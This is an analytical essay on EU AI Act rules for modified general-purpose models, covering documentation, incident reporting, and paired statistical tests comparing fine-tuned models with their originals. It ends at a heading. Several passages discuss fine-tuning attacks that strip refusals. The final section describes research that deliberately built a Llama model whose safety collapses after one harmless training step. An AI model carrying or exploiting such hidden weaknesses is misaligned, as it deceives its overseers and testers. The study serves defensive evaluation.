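In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and others argue more optimistically that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. This does not necessarily conflict with the OpenAI result. A model can learn a great deal from half of a dataset, so removing more of the dangerous material might work where removing half did not. But filtering can protect only against dangers that depend on specific knowledge, so it would do little to stop a modifier from making a model rude, biased or dishonest.

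Researchers have also tried to design models that resist being trained for harmful tasks. Wallace and colleagues cite several such methods, which they think developers will probably need in future. They expect that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer could then no longer justify a release by showing that the worst-case version of its model is too weak to be dangerous.

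### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, turns several of these measures into commitments for the most capable models. Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the chapter to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance another way.

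The chapter applies to very few companies. Its drafters state in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the systemic-risk duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI, and notes that xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Alibaba, which make the widely modified Llama and Qwen models, are not on the list.

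Signatories to the European Commission's code must make their safeguards robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they plan to release the model. When they test for dangerous abilities, they must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, for instance by fine-tuning the model themselves. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss. However, the code sets no minimum budget for the attacker that developers must assume, so a developer that assumes a weaker one can spend less on testing.

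The code also requires signatories to leave a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, abilities that the signatory's tests missed, and the chance that someone will disable the safeguards. Each signatory chooses the size of its margin and must justify it to the Commission's AI Office.

In the same report, the signatory must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. This would be very useful to modifiers as a list of changes that call for new tests. But the full report goes to the AI Office. The signatory has to publish a summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. A modifier may therefore never learn that its change has undermined one of the base developer's assumptions.

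The text is weaker on cooperation. In a recital, signatories recognise that it is important to work with modifiers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and that this may involve agreements to share information. No measure requires them to help a modifier test its version. The firmest commitment towards modifiers is about reporting serious incidents.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could then check how dangerous the model is without its refusals, and would not have to remove them first.

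If a model's risks turn out unacceptable, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Once the weights are public, the signatory can do little more than stop distributing them.

### When one model's results can stand in for another's

Full testing of every new version would be expensive, so the European Commission's code lets a signatory rely partly on earlier work. It can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, for the risk in question:

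1. it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm;
2. the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
3. it knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially.

The signatory then does not have to use independent external evaluators for that risk or give outsiders free access for later testing. It must still do its own assessment of the model rather than rely only on the reference model's results.

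A reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report. A model that was on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025 can also qualify without that assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model with little documented testing could therefore become the reference for a newer one.

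The signatory must also know the reference model well, including its design, abilities and safeguards. The code presumes that signatories know their own models this well. It presumes the same for another developer's model only if the signatory has all the information, including the weights, that it would need to carry out the full assessment itself.

This makes the shortcut much easier for base developers to use than for modifiers. Suppose a company retrains another developer's systemic-risk model so extensively that the company becomes a provider. If it worked through an API, it has no weights and does not meet the presumption. If it downloaded the weights, it may still lack information about the training data and earlier tests. In either case, it could try to show that it knows enough about the original model, but it would have to allow a wider safety margin for what it does not know. A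 base developer that shared its test results and methods could save the modifier a lot of work.

Benchmark scores also give only limited evidence of whether a modified model is as safe as the original. A fine-tuned model can keep the same skills but refuse far fewer dangerous requests. The third condition covers weakened safeguards, but mainly those the signatory knows about. A careful signatory would therefore test refusals as well as skills before relying on the original model's results.

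If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. This could affect several models at once if they relied on the same reference model.

### Unforeseen changes and the cost of strict limits

Even a well-funded developer cannot foresee every modification. OpenAI could test for biological and cyber threats because it already knew what to look for, but the developer of the car insurer's base model did not have that knowledge.

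Strict limits would reduce the number of untested changes but also block useful work. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon is also useful for developing vaccines and treatments. A ban on fine-tuning with data about dangerous viruses would stop a public health laboratory as well as a terrorist. The European Commission's code encourages developers to look for more precise methods that reduce such risks without unduly harming medical research, and acknowledges that these methods take more effort.

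A base developer that is held responsible for its customers' modifications may find it safest to forbid them. Williams and colleagues warn that this could hold back innovation and give more power to the companies that own the base models. Modifiers could not easily challenge a refusal, because only the base developer would know how much of its safety margin remained.

Rules that bind only the base developer would also leave a loophole. Williams and colleagues describe a company that is barred from training on certain data and sets up a subsidiary to do it instead. A regulator might have no direct power over the subsidiary unless the law held whoever controls the development responsible. The same problem would arise with an independent modifier that ignored the base developer's terms.

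Williams and colleagues still favour regulating base developers, with some flexibility. Each developer would have to identify which modifications could create unacceptable risks and add safeguards where feasible. The authorities would advise on how to identify and evaluate those modifications. The measures could differ between open and closed models. Because the researchers are unsure how well the measures would work, regulators would also monitor their effectiveness.

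## Passing documentation and incident reports between the parties

The EU AI Act requires base developers to give certain information to companies that build products on their models, but the standard form for this has no field for safety test results. Modifiers appear to have no general duty to tell the base developer what they changed. The two parties therefore share much of the information they need from each other only voluntarily or when a contract requires it. On Hugging Face, documentation tends to be shorter for derivatives than for the original model.

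### What the base developer must pass on

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, the first set is technical documentation that includes the results of the model's evaluation. The provider must give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The second set is for "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model into their products. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

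This wording leaves out some modifiers. The car insurer in the earlier example qualifies because it builds a chatbot. A researcher who fine-tunes a model and publishes only the new weights has no clear right to the information, because they have not built a system. A company that publishes only a model could exceed the one-third compute threshold and have to document its changes as a provider, but still have no express right to the base developer's documentation.

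*Annex XII* of the Act lists the minimum contents of the second set:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution;
- the architecture, number of parameters, and format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the software, infrastructure and instructions needed to build the model into a system;
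- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated it.

The *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU's Code of Practice, turns these requirements into a questionnaire. For each item, it shows whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Those companies should receive their part without having to ask, while the authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests it and states the legal basis and purpose.

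| Subject | Companies building on the model | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name and public versions | Also proof of authenticity, such as a file hash |
| Number of parameters | A range, such as 5 to 15 billion | The AI Office gets the number to at least two significant figures |
| Training data | Type, broad source and curation methods | Also how the developer obtained and selected it, how much there was and its main characteristics |
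| Bias in the data | No separate entry | Methods used to detect it |
| Training process | No entry | Main steps, key design choices and the reasons for them |
| Training compute | No entry | The AI Office gets the number to at least two significant figures, national authorities the order of magnitude |
| Models it derives from | Names and relevant versions | The same |

Annex XII lists the number of parameters, but the form gives companies only a range, which seems to be less than the annex requires. This matters mainly to API customers, who cannot count the parameters themselves.

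The missing compute figure makes it harder for a modifier to apply the one-third rule. Suppose an API customer knows that the developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, but knows only that the model has between 5 and 15 billion parameters. The formula 6 × *P* × *D* then puts the original compute between 4.5 × 10²³ and 1.35 × 10²⁴ operations. This threefold range is much wider than the 30% margin the Commission accepts for estimates.

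The car insurer would also learn little about discrimination from the form. The base developer indicates where the data came from by ticking broad categories such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data. The developer's description of how it looked for bias goes only to the authorities. The form has no line for test results, although companies receive a list of any evaluation code the developer makes available.

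The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to publish contact details that companies can use to request more information, and to answer requests within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. The requested information must be necessary for understanding the model's capabilities and limitations and for complying with the AI Act.

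This is probably the insurer's best way to get the results of any discrimination tests run on the base model, since bias is a limitation that matters for its product. The base developer could object that car insurance is not a high-risk use and that the insurer's duty not to discriminate comes from other laws. A firm building a recruitment tool would have a stronger claim, because it needs the information to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. A modifier near the compute threshold could argue that it needs to know how much compute was used to train the base model to work out whether it has a provider's duties. However, the chapter does not oblige a base developer to run new tests.

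### Trade secrets and the open-source exemption

Article 53 requires developers to inform other companies, subject to protections for intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. It does not specify whether a developer can use these protections to withhold an item listed in Annex XII. A developer could often protect its secrets and still share useful information, such as a test score, the number of cases and the kinds of failure, while keeping the questions private.

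Confidentiality can also stop information from passing down a chain of modifiers. If the first modifier receives details in confidence, it may not be free to share them with the second. The second would then have to ask a base developer that may never have heard of it.

Developers of many open models owe neither set of documentation, because the Act's open-source exemption covers both unless the model has systemic risk. The people with the most freedom to change a model may therefore receive the least documentation about it. Open weights partly make up for this by letting modifiers test the original model themselves, but modifiers cannot recover the training data from the weights or find out which tests the developer ran and abandoned.

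### What the modifier adds

A modifier does not have to write the base model's documentation again. Recital 109 of the Act, as quoted by Hacker and Holweg, gives the example of "complementing the already existing technical documentation" with information on the changes, including new sources of training data. The documentation form has a line where a modifier that has become a provider names the base model and the relevant version.

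Linking to the base developer's documentation and recording changes separately also avoids conflicting descriptions of the same model. If the developer later finds a mistake in its account of the training data, it has to correct only one document, whereas copies made by fifty modifiers would all remain wrong.

Most modifiers stay far below the compute threshold, so this duty does not apply to them. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, warns that the Act's transparency aims could fail if nobody updates the documentation after these smaller modifications. It interprets the original provider as implicitly remaining responsible. That is hard to apply to open models, whose developers cannot know about every derivative, and it fits poorly with a recital that limits a party's duties to its own modification.

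The gap is worse when a model passes through several companies. Suppose one company lightly fine-tunes a base model and publishes the result, and a second company builds a product on it. The base developer may owe the second company documentation of the original model, but no one clearly owes it a description of the first company's changes.

A short change record would fill most of this gap. Hacker and Holweg suggest that small firms use documentation templates but do not supply one. The following example is for the car insurer's chatbot. The names, dates and test results are invented, but the compute figures come from the earlier calculation.

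| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Version 1, 3 November 2026, by the insurer's model-risk team |
| Exact base version | "ExampleBase 8B", release 1.2; revision identifier and file hashes attached |
| Change made | Fine-tuning of all weights, one pass through the data; hash of the new weights attached |
| Data added | 100 million tokens of car insurance applications and decisions, 2016 to 2025, without names or addresses; few applicants under 21 |
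| Training compute | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 0.0007% of the original 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Intended use | Advising staff on car insurance applications; not for life or health insurance, and not for refusing anyone without human review |
| Tests repeated | 500 harmful requests; 1,000 pairs of applications identical except for the applicant's nationality |
| Differences found | Harmful requests fulfilled: 10 before, 45 after. Pairs with different outcomes: 12 before, 60 after. Release on hold |
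| Safeguards changed | Removed the base developer's recommended input filter, which blocked descriptions of accidents; added a narrower one |
| Contact for incidents | The insurer's model-risk team; the base developer's address for reporting flaws |

The hashes tie the test results to a particular version of the model, because a hash changes if even one number in the file does. If the insurer retrains the model on the same data, the new version has a different hash and needs new test results, because models trained with different random seeds in experiments gave harmful answers at noticeably different rates.

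The entry on safeguards is useful because a company that received only the model files would not know that the original developer had tested the model with a filter in place. The tests and differences are worth recording even when they show no deterioration, so that the next modifier can see what someone has already checked.

Not all of the record has to be public. The insurer could publish the base model's version, the intended use and a contact, and share the details of its data and test failures only with the base developer, customers or a regulator.

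### Reporting incidents to the base developer

The Act's incident-reporting rules depend on the kind of model or system. For general-purpose models, Hacker and Holweg list incident reporting among the duties in Article 55, which covers only providers of models with systemic risk. A modifier therefore has this duty only if it becomes the provider of such a model. The car insurer would not have it, because it fine-tuned a small model.

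Orrick concludes that the Act does not require modifiers to send information upstream to the original provider. Article 53 supports this on documentation, since it requires model providers to give information to authorities, companies building on the model and the public, but not to upstream providers. The Code's transparency chapter contains no such requirement either.

Incident reporting for high-risk systems needs a separate check, because Orrick's article does not discuss the Act's section on sharing information about serious incidents, which is in the chapter on monitoring products after release. The maker of a recruitment tool therefore can't conclude from Orrick's reading that it has nothing to report.

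When a company makes a small change to an ordinary model, the base developer may therefore hear about a failure only if that company chooses to report it. Suppose 40 companies fine-tune the same base model, and each sees its version give dangerous advice about medication once. Each may dismiss its case as a fluke or blame its own data. Only a party that receives all 40 reports can see that the fault probably lies in the base model and warn companies that have not yet encountered it.

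To be useful, an incident report has to identify the base and modified versions of the model, give the input, output and settings, and describe the harm. It should also state whether the original model fails in the same way, if the modifier can test this. Without that information, the base developer may spend time looking for a fault that the modifier introduced. In the insurer's case, the report would also have to leave out the applicant's personal details.

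Modifiers have reasons not to report incidents to the base developer. A report can reveal what data they use or what product they are planning, and the base developer may sell a competing product. A report can also become evidence in a claim for damages. Orrick recommends that base developers use their contracts to get timely information, but someone who downloads open weights may not have negotiated a contract.

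The base developer faces a similar problem when it wants to warn modifiers. It can write to its API customers, but it usually has no list of the people who downloaded a model or received a copy from someone else. To reach them, it has to post a public notice on the model's page and hope they check it.

### When the base model is updated or withdrawn

Signatories of the Code must update their documentation when relevant information changes, including for updated versions of the same model. They must keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model went on the market, so that a modifier or investigator can later find out what the developer said about a particular version of the model.

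An update to the base model does not automatically change a modified model that runs on the modifier's own computers. The modifier can keep using the old weights, but they will still have any fault that the update fixed. If the modifier moves to the new version, it has to apply its changes again and repeat the tests.

A modifier that uses LoRA tests its adapter *BA* with the original weights *W*. If the base developer releases updated weights *W′* in the same format, the old adapter may still load. The product then runs on *W′* + *BA*, a combination nobody has tested, even though the modifier's own file is unchanged. Recording the exact base version lets software detect the mismatch.

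An API customer has less control. If the base developer replaces the model without changing its name, the customer's prompts and filters may work differently. If the developer shuts down a base model, fine-tuned versions on its servers may also stop working. The customer would then have to fine-tune a successor, and the old test results would no longer apply to its product.

The Code's transparency chapter has no procedure for telling modifiers that a developer has withdrawn a model, and its 10-year rule requires developers to keep only the documents, not the model. If a developer released an API model in 2026 and deleted it in 2028, it would have to keep the documentation until 2036, but nobody could run the model again unless someone had kept a copy. Hacker and Holweg's proposed store of reference copies would address this.

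A modifier can reduce the disruption by asking in advance how long a version will remain available, how much notice it will get before withdrawal and whether it can export its fine-tuned weights. If the base developer withdraws a model for safety reasons, the modifier also needs to know what the fault was. A flaw in the model's refusals may affect every derivative, but derivatives may be unaffected if the problem was in the developer's own web interface.

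### Keeping the records linked

The usual document for a published model is a model card, a page describing what the model does, how well it performs and what its limits are. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains that Hugging Face adopted model cards and stores each model as a Git repository, which keeps a history of changes to its files. A modifier can therefore cite the exact revision it downloaded, as well as the model's name.

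Hugging Face also lets uploaders add a tag that names a model's parent and shows whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge. Software can follow these tags to draw a family tree. The tags contain the parent's name but not its revision, so they would link the insurer's model to "ExampleBase 8B" without showing which release it used. They also depend on uploaders to fill them in.

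A machine-readable bill of materials would go further by listing a product's components in a structured format that software can read. For the insurer's chatbot, it could list the base model and its hash, the fine-tuning dataset, the document store, the filters and the software libraries, with a version and licence for each. If someone found a fault in release 1.2 of the base model, a company with hundreds of products could search its lists for that release's hash instead of asking every team. The list would show only what the product contains, not whether the chatbot discriminates, so it should also point to the change record and test results.

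Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary public register for companies that modify general-purpose models. It would record the main features of each modified model and let modifiers share safety information and learn from one another. The EU database under Article 71 of the Act covers only high-risk systems and holds only descriptive information about them. The proposed register would make it easier to find modified models, such as the insurer's, that companies do not publish on a hosting site.

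A voluntary register would probably attract careful companies first and miss those that most need watching. Hacker and Holweg give base developers a legal incentive to use their proposed store of reference copies, because a developer that did not deposit its model could have to prove in court that the original did not cause the harm. They suggest no similar incentive for modifiers, who would gain mainly in reputation from registering. They also do not specify who would run the register or which modifications would be too small to include. Hugging Face already hosts millions of models, so a register that accepted every quantised copy would be hard to search.

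Hacker and Holweg advise companies to keep an inventory of their AI models and an audit trail, a dated history of changes and decisions that could later serve as evidence. If these internal records used the same identifiers as the base developer's documentation, a company could add them to a public register without much extra work.

### How well developers document models in practice

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* provides the broadest evidence on how documentation changes as people modify models. Benjamin Laufer and his co-authors collected the tags and model cards of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared each recorded parent with the models derived from it. Some lineages run to nearly 40 generations, so small losses of information at each step can add up.

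About 67% of all the models had a model card. Half of the cards were under about 240 words. Models that belonged to a family tree almost always had a card, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

A modifier that follows Recital 109 and describes only its changes should produce a shorter document than the base developer, so a shorter card is not necessarily worse. The automatically generated text is more worrying, because software can fill in the training settings but probably not what the modifier intended or which harms it considered. The researchers measured the cards' length and wording, not whether they were accurate or included safety tests, so the study cannot show how many derivatives have an adequate record.

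The licence also changed in 14.98% of 320,065 links between a parent model and a derivative, or about 48,000 links. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive licences or "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to stay open on the same terms. For example, when a derivative of a model under Google's Gemma licence had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

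Releasing a Gemma derivative under the MIT licence can hide safety restrictions from the next modifier. The Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. The MIT licence contains no such terms, so someone who reads only the derivative's label may not learn that the restrictions exist. The researchers note that some of these licence changes may breach the original terms, but they did not assess individual cases.

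The study has other limits. It covers only relationships that uploaders recorded, and Hugging Face has changed its forms and automatic documentation over time. It also includes hobby projects that nobody uses, so a company's commercial fine-tune may have better records than the average model in the study.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of the largest developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Several matter directly to modifiers, including whether the developer names the models its own model derives from, publishes a change log and explains how it retires old versions.

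Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information, partly with AI agents, and checked each item by hand. The method has changed since the index began, which makes the scores harder to compare.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Main change in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
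| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, often with new disclosures |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New indicators; some companies assessed without a report |

The 17-point fall in 2025 therefore does not mean that disclosure declined by that much. Most companies scored in both years did score lower in 2025, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, but the new indicators may explain part of this. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

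The differences between companies in the same year are more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that released their models' weights were not always open about other things. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are widely modified, so many modifiers start with little public information about how their base model was developed.

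Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute and how people use their models after release. Most published some safety evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a modified model scores below the published results, the modifier may therefore think it has lost ability when it has only lost memorised answers.

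The index measures public disclosure, so it excludes what a developer gives its customers in confidence. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places.

Some disclosures have stopped. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but in 2025 it gave no compute figure. If a modifier knows that a base model took that much compute, the one-third threshold is 2 × 10²³ operations, but if it doesn't know and cannot estimate the figure, the fallback threshold is a sixth as high.

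## Testing the modified model against the original

Running the same tests on a modified model and its original shows what the modification changed. Hacker and Holweg make this comparison central to federated compliance and use it to decide which party is responsible for a fault. It works best for common failures, because rare ones can take tens of thousands of prompts to compare. For some kinds of fault, the comparison identifies the wrong party.

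### The procedure

Written out in full, the procedure that Hacker and Holweg outline has five steps:

1. The base developer runs standard benchmarks on the original and publishes the results, along with the settings it used.
2. The modifier obtains the exact version it started from and checks that it can reproduce those results.
3. The modifier repeats the tests on its modified model with the same settings.
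4. The modifier writes further tests for its own use and runs them on both models.
5. The modifier or an independent tester compares the answers prompt by prompt and looks for the cause of each difference.

Hacker and Holweg do not mention step 2, but without it a difference between the two models' results might come from the modifier's software instead of its training. They also do not say that the modifier should run its own tests on the original model, although their car insurance example depends on this.

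| | Original model | Insurer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| General tests, such as harmful requests | Base developer runs them and publishes the results | Insurer repeats them |
| Insurance tests, such as pairs of applications that differ only in nationality | Insurer runs them, if it has access to the original | Insurer runs them |

The insurer also has to compare the modified model with the exact model it was built from. Developers often publish a raw version of a model, which only continues text, alongside an instruction-trained version that has learned to refuse harmful requests. If a company fine-tunes the raw version and compares the result with the instruction-trained one, the missing refusals will look like damage from the fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* uses instruction-trained models as the reference and counts the raw versions among the fine-tuned models in its averages. That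 may suit a study of how to repair unsafe models, but it doesn't suit a comparison meant to assign responsibility.

Hacker and Holweg argue that the procedure scales well because the testing structure stays the same however many companies take part. If 50 companies modify one base model, the developer needs to run the general tests only once. This saving does not apply to step 4, because each company needs the original model's answers to its own tests. In a chain of modifications, testing each version against the one before it shows which company introduced a fault.

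### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a modifier sends 2,000 harmful requests to each model. The original wrongly fulfils 20 of them (1.0%) and the modified model 50 (2.5%), a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Another set of 2,000 requests would give somewhat different numbers, so the modifier needs a margin of error. If each model received its own random set of *n* prompts, and the failure rates were *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference would be

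SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

| Prompts per model | Original fails | Modified model fails | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 50 | 1.5 points | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| 200 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 points | −1.1 to 4.1 |

With 2,000 prompts, the modifier has good evidence that its model is worse. With 200, the interval includes zero, so the same difference in failure rates could easily be due to chance. The formula is only approximate for so few failures, but an exact test leads to the same conclusion. The small test does not show that the modification was safe either, because the interval also includes a rise of four percentage points in the failure rate.

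Rare failures need far more prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

prompts. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, that is about 23,500 per model. A small company might not be able to write that many realistic prompts, yet in a service that receives a million risky requests a year, the rise would mean 1,000 more failures.

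### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The calculation above treats the two models' results as independent, but they are not, because both models receive the same prompts and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. A paired analysis accounts for this by using only the prompts on which the results differ.

Suppose the original model fails 20 tests and the modified model fails 50, including 15 of the same 20. The modification has then fixed 5 failures and introduced 35 new ones.

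| | Modified model passes | Modified model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 1,945 | 35 |
| Original fails | 5 | 15 |

If *b* is the number of new failures and *c* the number of repaired ones, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, which is still 1.5 points. Its standard error is now

SE = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*,

and the 95% interval narrows to between 0.9 and 2.1 points. The gain depends on how much the failures overlap. If the two models failed on entirely different prompts, the interval would stay at about 0.7 to 2.3.

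McNemar's test (1947) uses the same two numbers. If the modification had made the model neither safer nor less safe, each of the 40 changed results would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure. The chance of 35 or more new failures would then be less than one in a million.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted this test to language models at Amazon to check whether changes that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. In one experiment, they lowered the numerical precision of some of the calculations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its score on 25,282 benchmark questions fell by 0.79 points. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would give an interval for the loss of about −0.1 to 1.7 points, which includes zero. The paired interval is about 0.4 to 1.2 points, so the loss was almost certainly real.

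Pairing also helps with rare failures. In the best case, where the modified model repairs none of the original's failures, about 7,900 prompts would be enough to detect the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, instead of 23,500. The 200-prompt test would be too small even with pairing. If it found three new failures and no repairs, the chance of such a result from a harmless modification would still be one in eight.

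Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening tests by removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness, and it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. The remaining questions still captured at least 85% of the changed results in two compressed versions of the model. Removing questions this way is riskier for safety tests after fine-tuning, because the modified model may start to fulfil a request that the original refused every time.

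### Random outputs and errors in grading

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, because the software usually picks words with some randomness. Fraser and colleagues put 440 unsafe requests to the same models five times at a temperature of 0.7. The results varied enough to change a researcher's conclusion, generally more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. One run per model can therefore mislead a modifier looking for a small change.

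Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness but not all variation. Computers round numbers, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and these differences can add up until the model outputs a different word. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model again, 1.3% of the scores changed. Running it on different software or hardware changed up to 2.8%. Average accuracy barely changed, because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

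A modifier can measure this background variation by running the original model twice on the same prompts and comparing the results. If the two runs disagree on 30 prompts, 40 disagreements between the original and the modified model are unremarkable on their own. It matters more whether the modified model's new failures clearly outnumber the failures it fixed. Running each prompt several times also helps, but running 2,000 prompts five times is less informative than running 10,000 different prompts once, because the repeated runs don't test any requests outside the original 2,000.

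Both models must also be tested at the same settings. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of their Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. If the base developer tested at 0 and the modifier at 0.7, the modifier could mistake the effect of temperature for an effect of its training.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an AI grader wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as harmful. It would report about 20 false failures in 2,000 answers, as many as the original model's total in the example. People can check the few dozen answers the grader flags, and should also read a sample of those it passes.

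### Running many tests at once

A modifier that runs enough tests will eventually find a difference by chance. If it compares the models on 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One correction divides the 5% among the tests, so that a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

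Combining all the tests into one avoids this problem but can hide a serious fault in a single area. Suppose the 2,000 prompts include 100 on each of 20 subjects. The 30 additional failures might all concern self-harm, raising the failure rate on that subject from 1% to 31% while the overall rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points.

Kübler and colleagues therefore combine the results in three ways. They pool all the questions, examine the subject with the largest drop, and use Fisher's method, which merges the probabilities from the separate tests. They flag a model if any of the three gives a significant result, which can raise the risk of a false alarm to as much as three times the chosen level. A modifier should choose its method before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the one that makes its model look safest.

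### The attribution rule

Hacker and Holweg assign responsibility by asking whether the original has the same fault:

- if the original already has it, the base developer is responsible;
- if only the modified model has it, the modifier is responsible;
- if the modification makes an existing fault worse, both may be.

The example with 2,000 prompts belongs in the last group. In the paired results, the 15 shared failures point to the base developer and the 35 new ones to the modifier. To investigate an incident, a tester could run the prompt that caused it many times on both models. If the original gave the harmful answer once in 100 runs and the modified model gave it 30 times, the modification would explain most of the risk.

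Under the rule, the base developer clearly benefits from cooperating, because a good result on the original model is evidence in its favour. The rule also gives the modifier a reason to test before release. Hacker and Holweg expect the results to help the two companies settle costs between themselves.

Hacker and Holweg would clear the original model if it does not produce the harmful output "with statistical significance". This part of the rule needs tightening, because a small test can easily miss a real fault, and the base developer would then benefit from weak testing. For example, if the original model fails on 0.5% of prompts, a test with 200 prompts has a 37% chance of showing no failures.

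A better rule would clear the original only if the test was large enough to rule out an unacceptable failure rate. When a model passes all *n* prompts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 2,000 prompts, that limit is about 0.15%. The parties would still have to agree on an acceptable rate for the harm in question.

Hacker and Holweg also go too far when they conclude that if only the insurer's chatbot discriminates, the problem must lie in the fine-tuning data. It could also lie in the prompt, the training settings or the way the software turns an answer into a decision. The insurer can test these separately, for instance by running the original model with the insurer's prompt. The insurer controls all of these causes, so the rule would still identify the right company, but the insurer needs to know which one to fix.

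### Weaknesses that only modification exposes

Two models can give identical answers and still react differently to further training. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. In model A both weights are 1, and in model B they are 10 and 0.1. Both models return any input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

Suppose one training step is meant to raise the output slightly. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the other, so the step adds 0.01 × *w*₂ to *w*₁ and 0.01 × *w*₁ to *w*₂.

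| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Model B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of questioning can establish that a neural network will stay safe after a single training step. Networks with more weights can hide more bad behaviour from such questioning.

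They also built such models on purpose. Their altered version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe responses to 95.4% of the harmful instructions in one standard test. After a single training step on 32 harmless examples, that figure fell to 8.5%. The ordinary version's figure barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.3%.

In this case, the attribution rule would wrongly assign the fault to the modifier, because the original model passed its tests and the fault appeared only after the modification. The modifier's data was harmless, and the base developer had built in the weakness. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces models this fragile. They think milder forms of this weakness may occur naturally, but how often is unknown.

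The best way to find the source of a fault is to test the modification as well as the model. An investigator can make the same change to a different base model and make other harmless changes to the suspect one. If the fault appears in the suspect model after several unrelated changes, but not in the other model, the base developer is the more likely source. The proof does not rule out this method because it concerns tests of unmodified models.

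Such an investigation needs several datasets. When Bakman and colleagues used school maths problems for the training step, their altered Llama model still gave safe responses 92.3% of the time. A base developer that tried only maths data before release would probably have missed the weakness.

### Faults that arise from a combination

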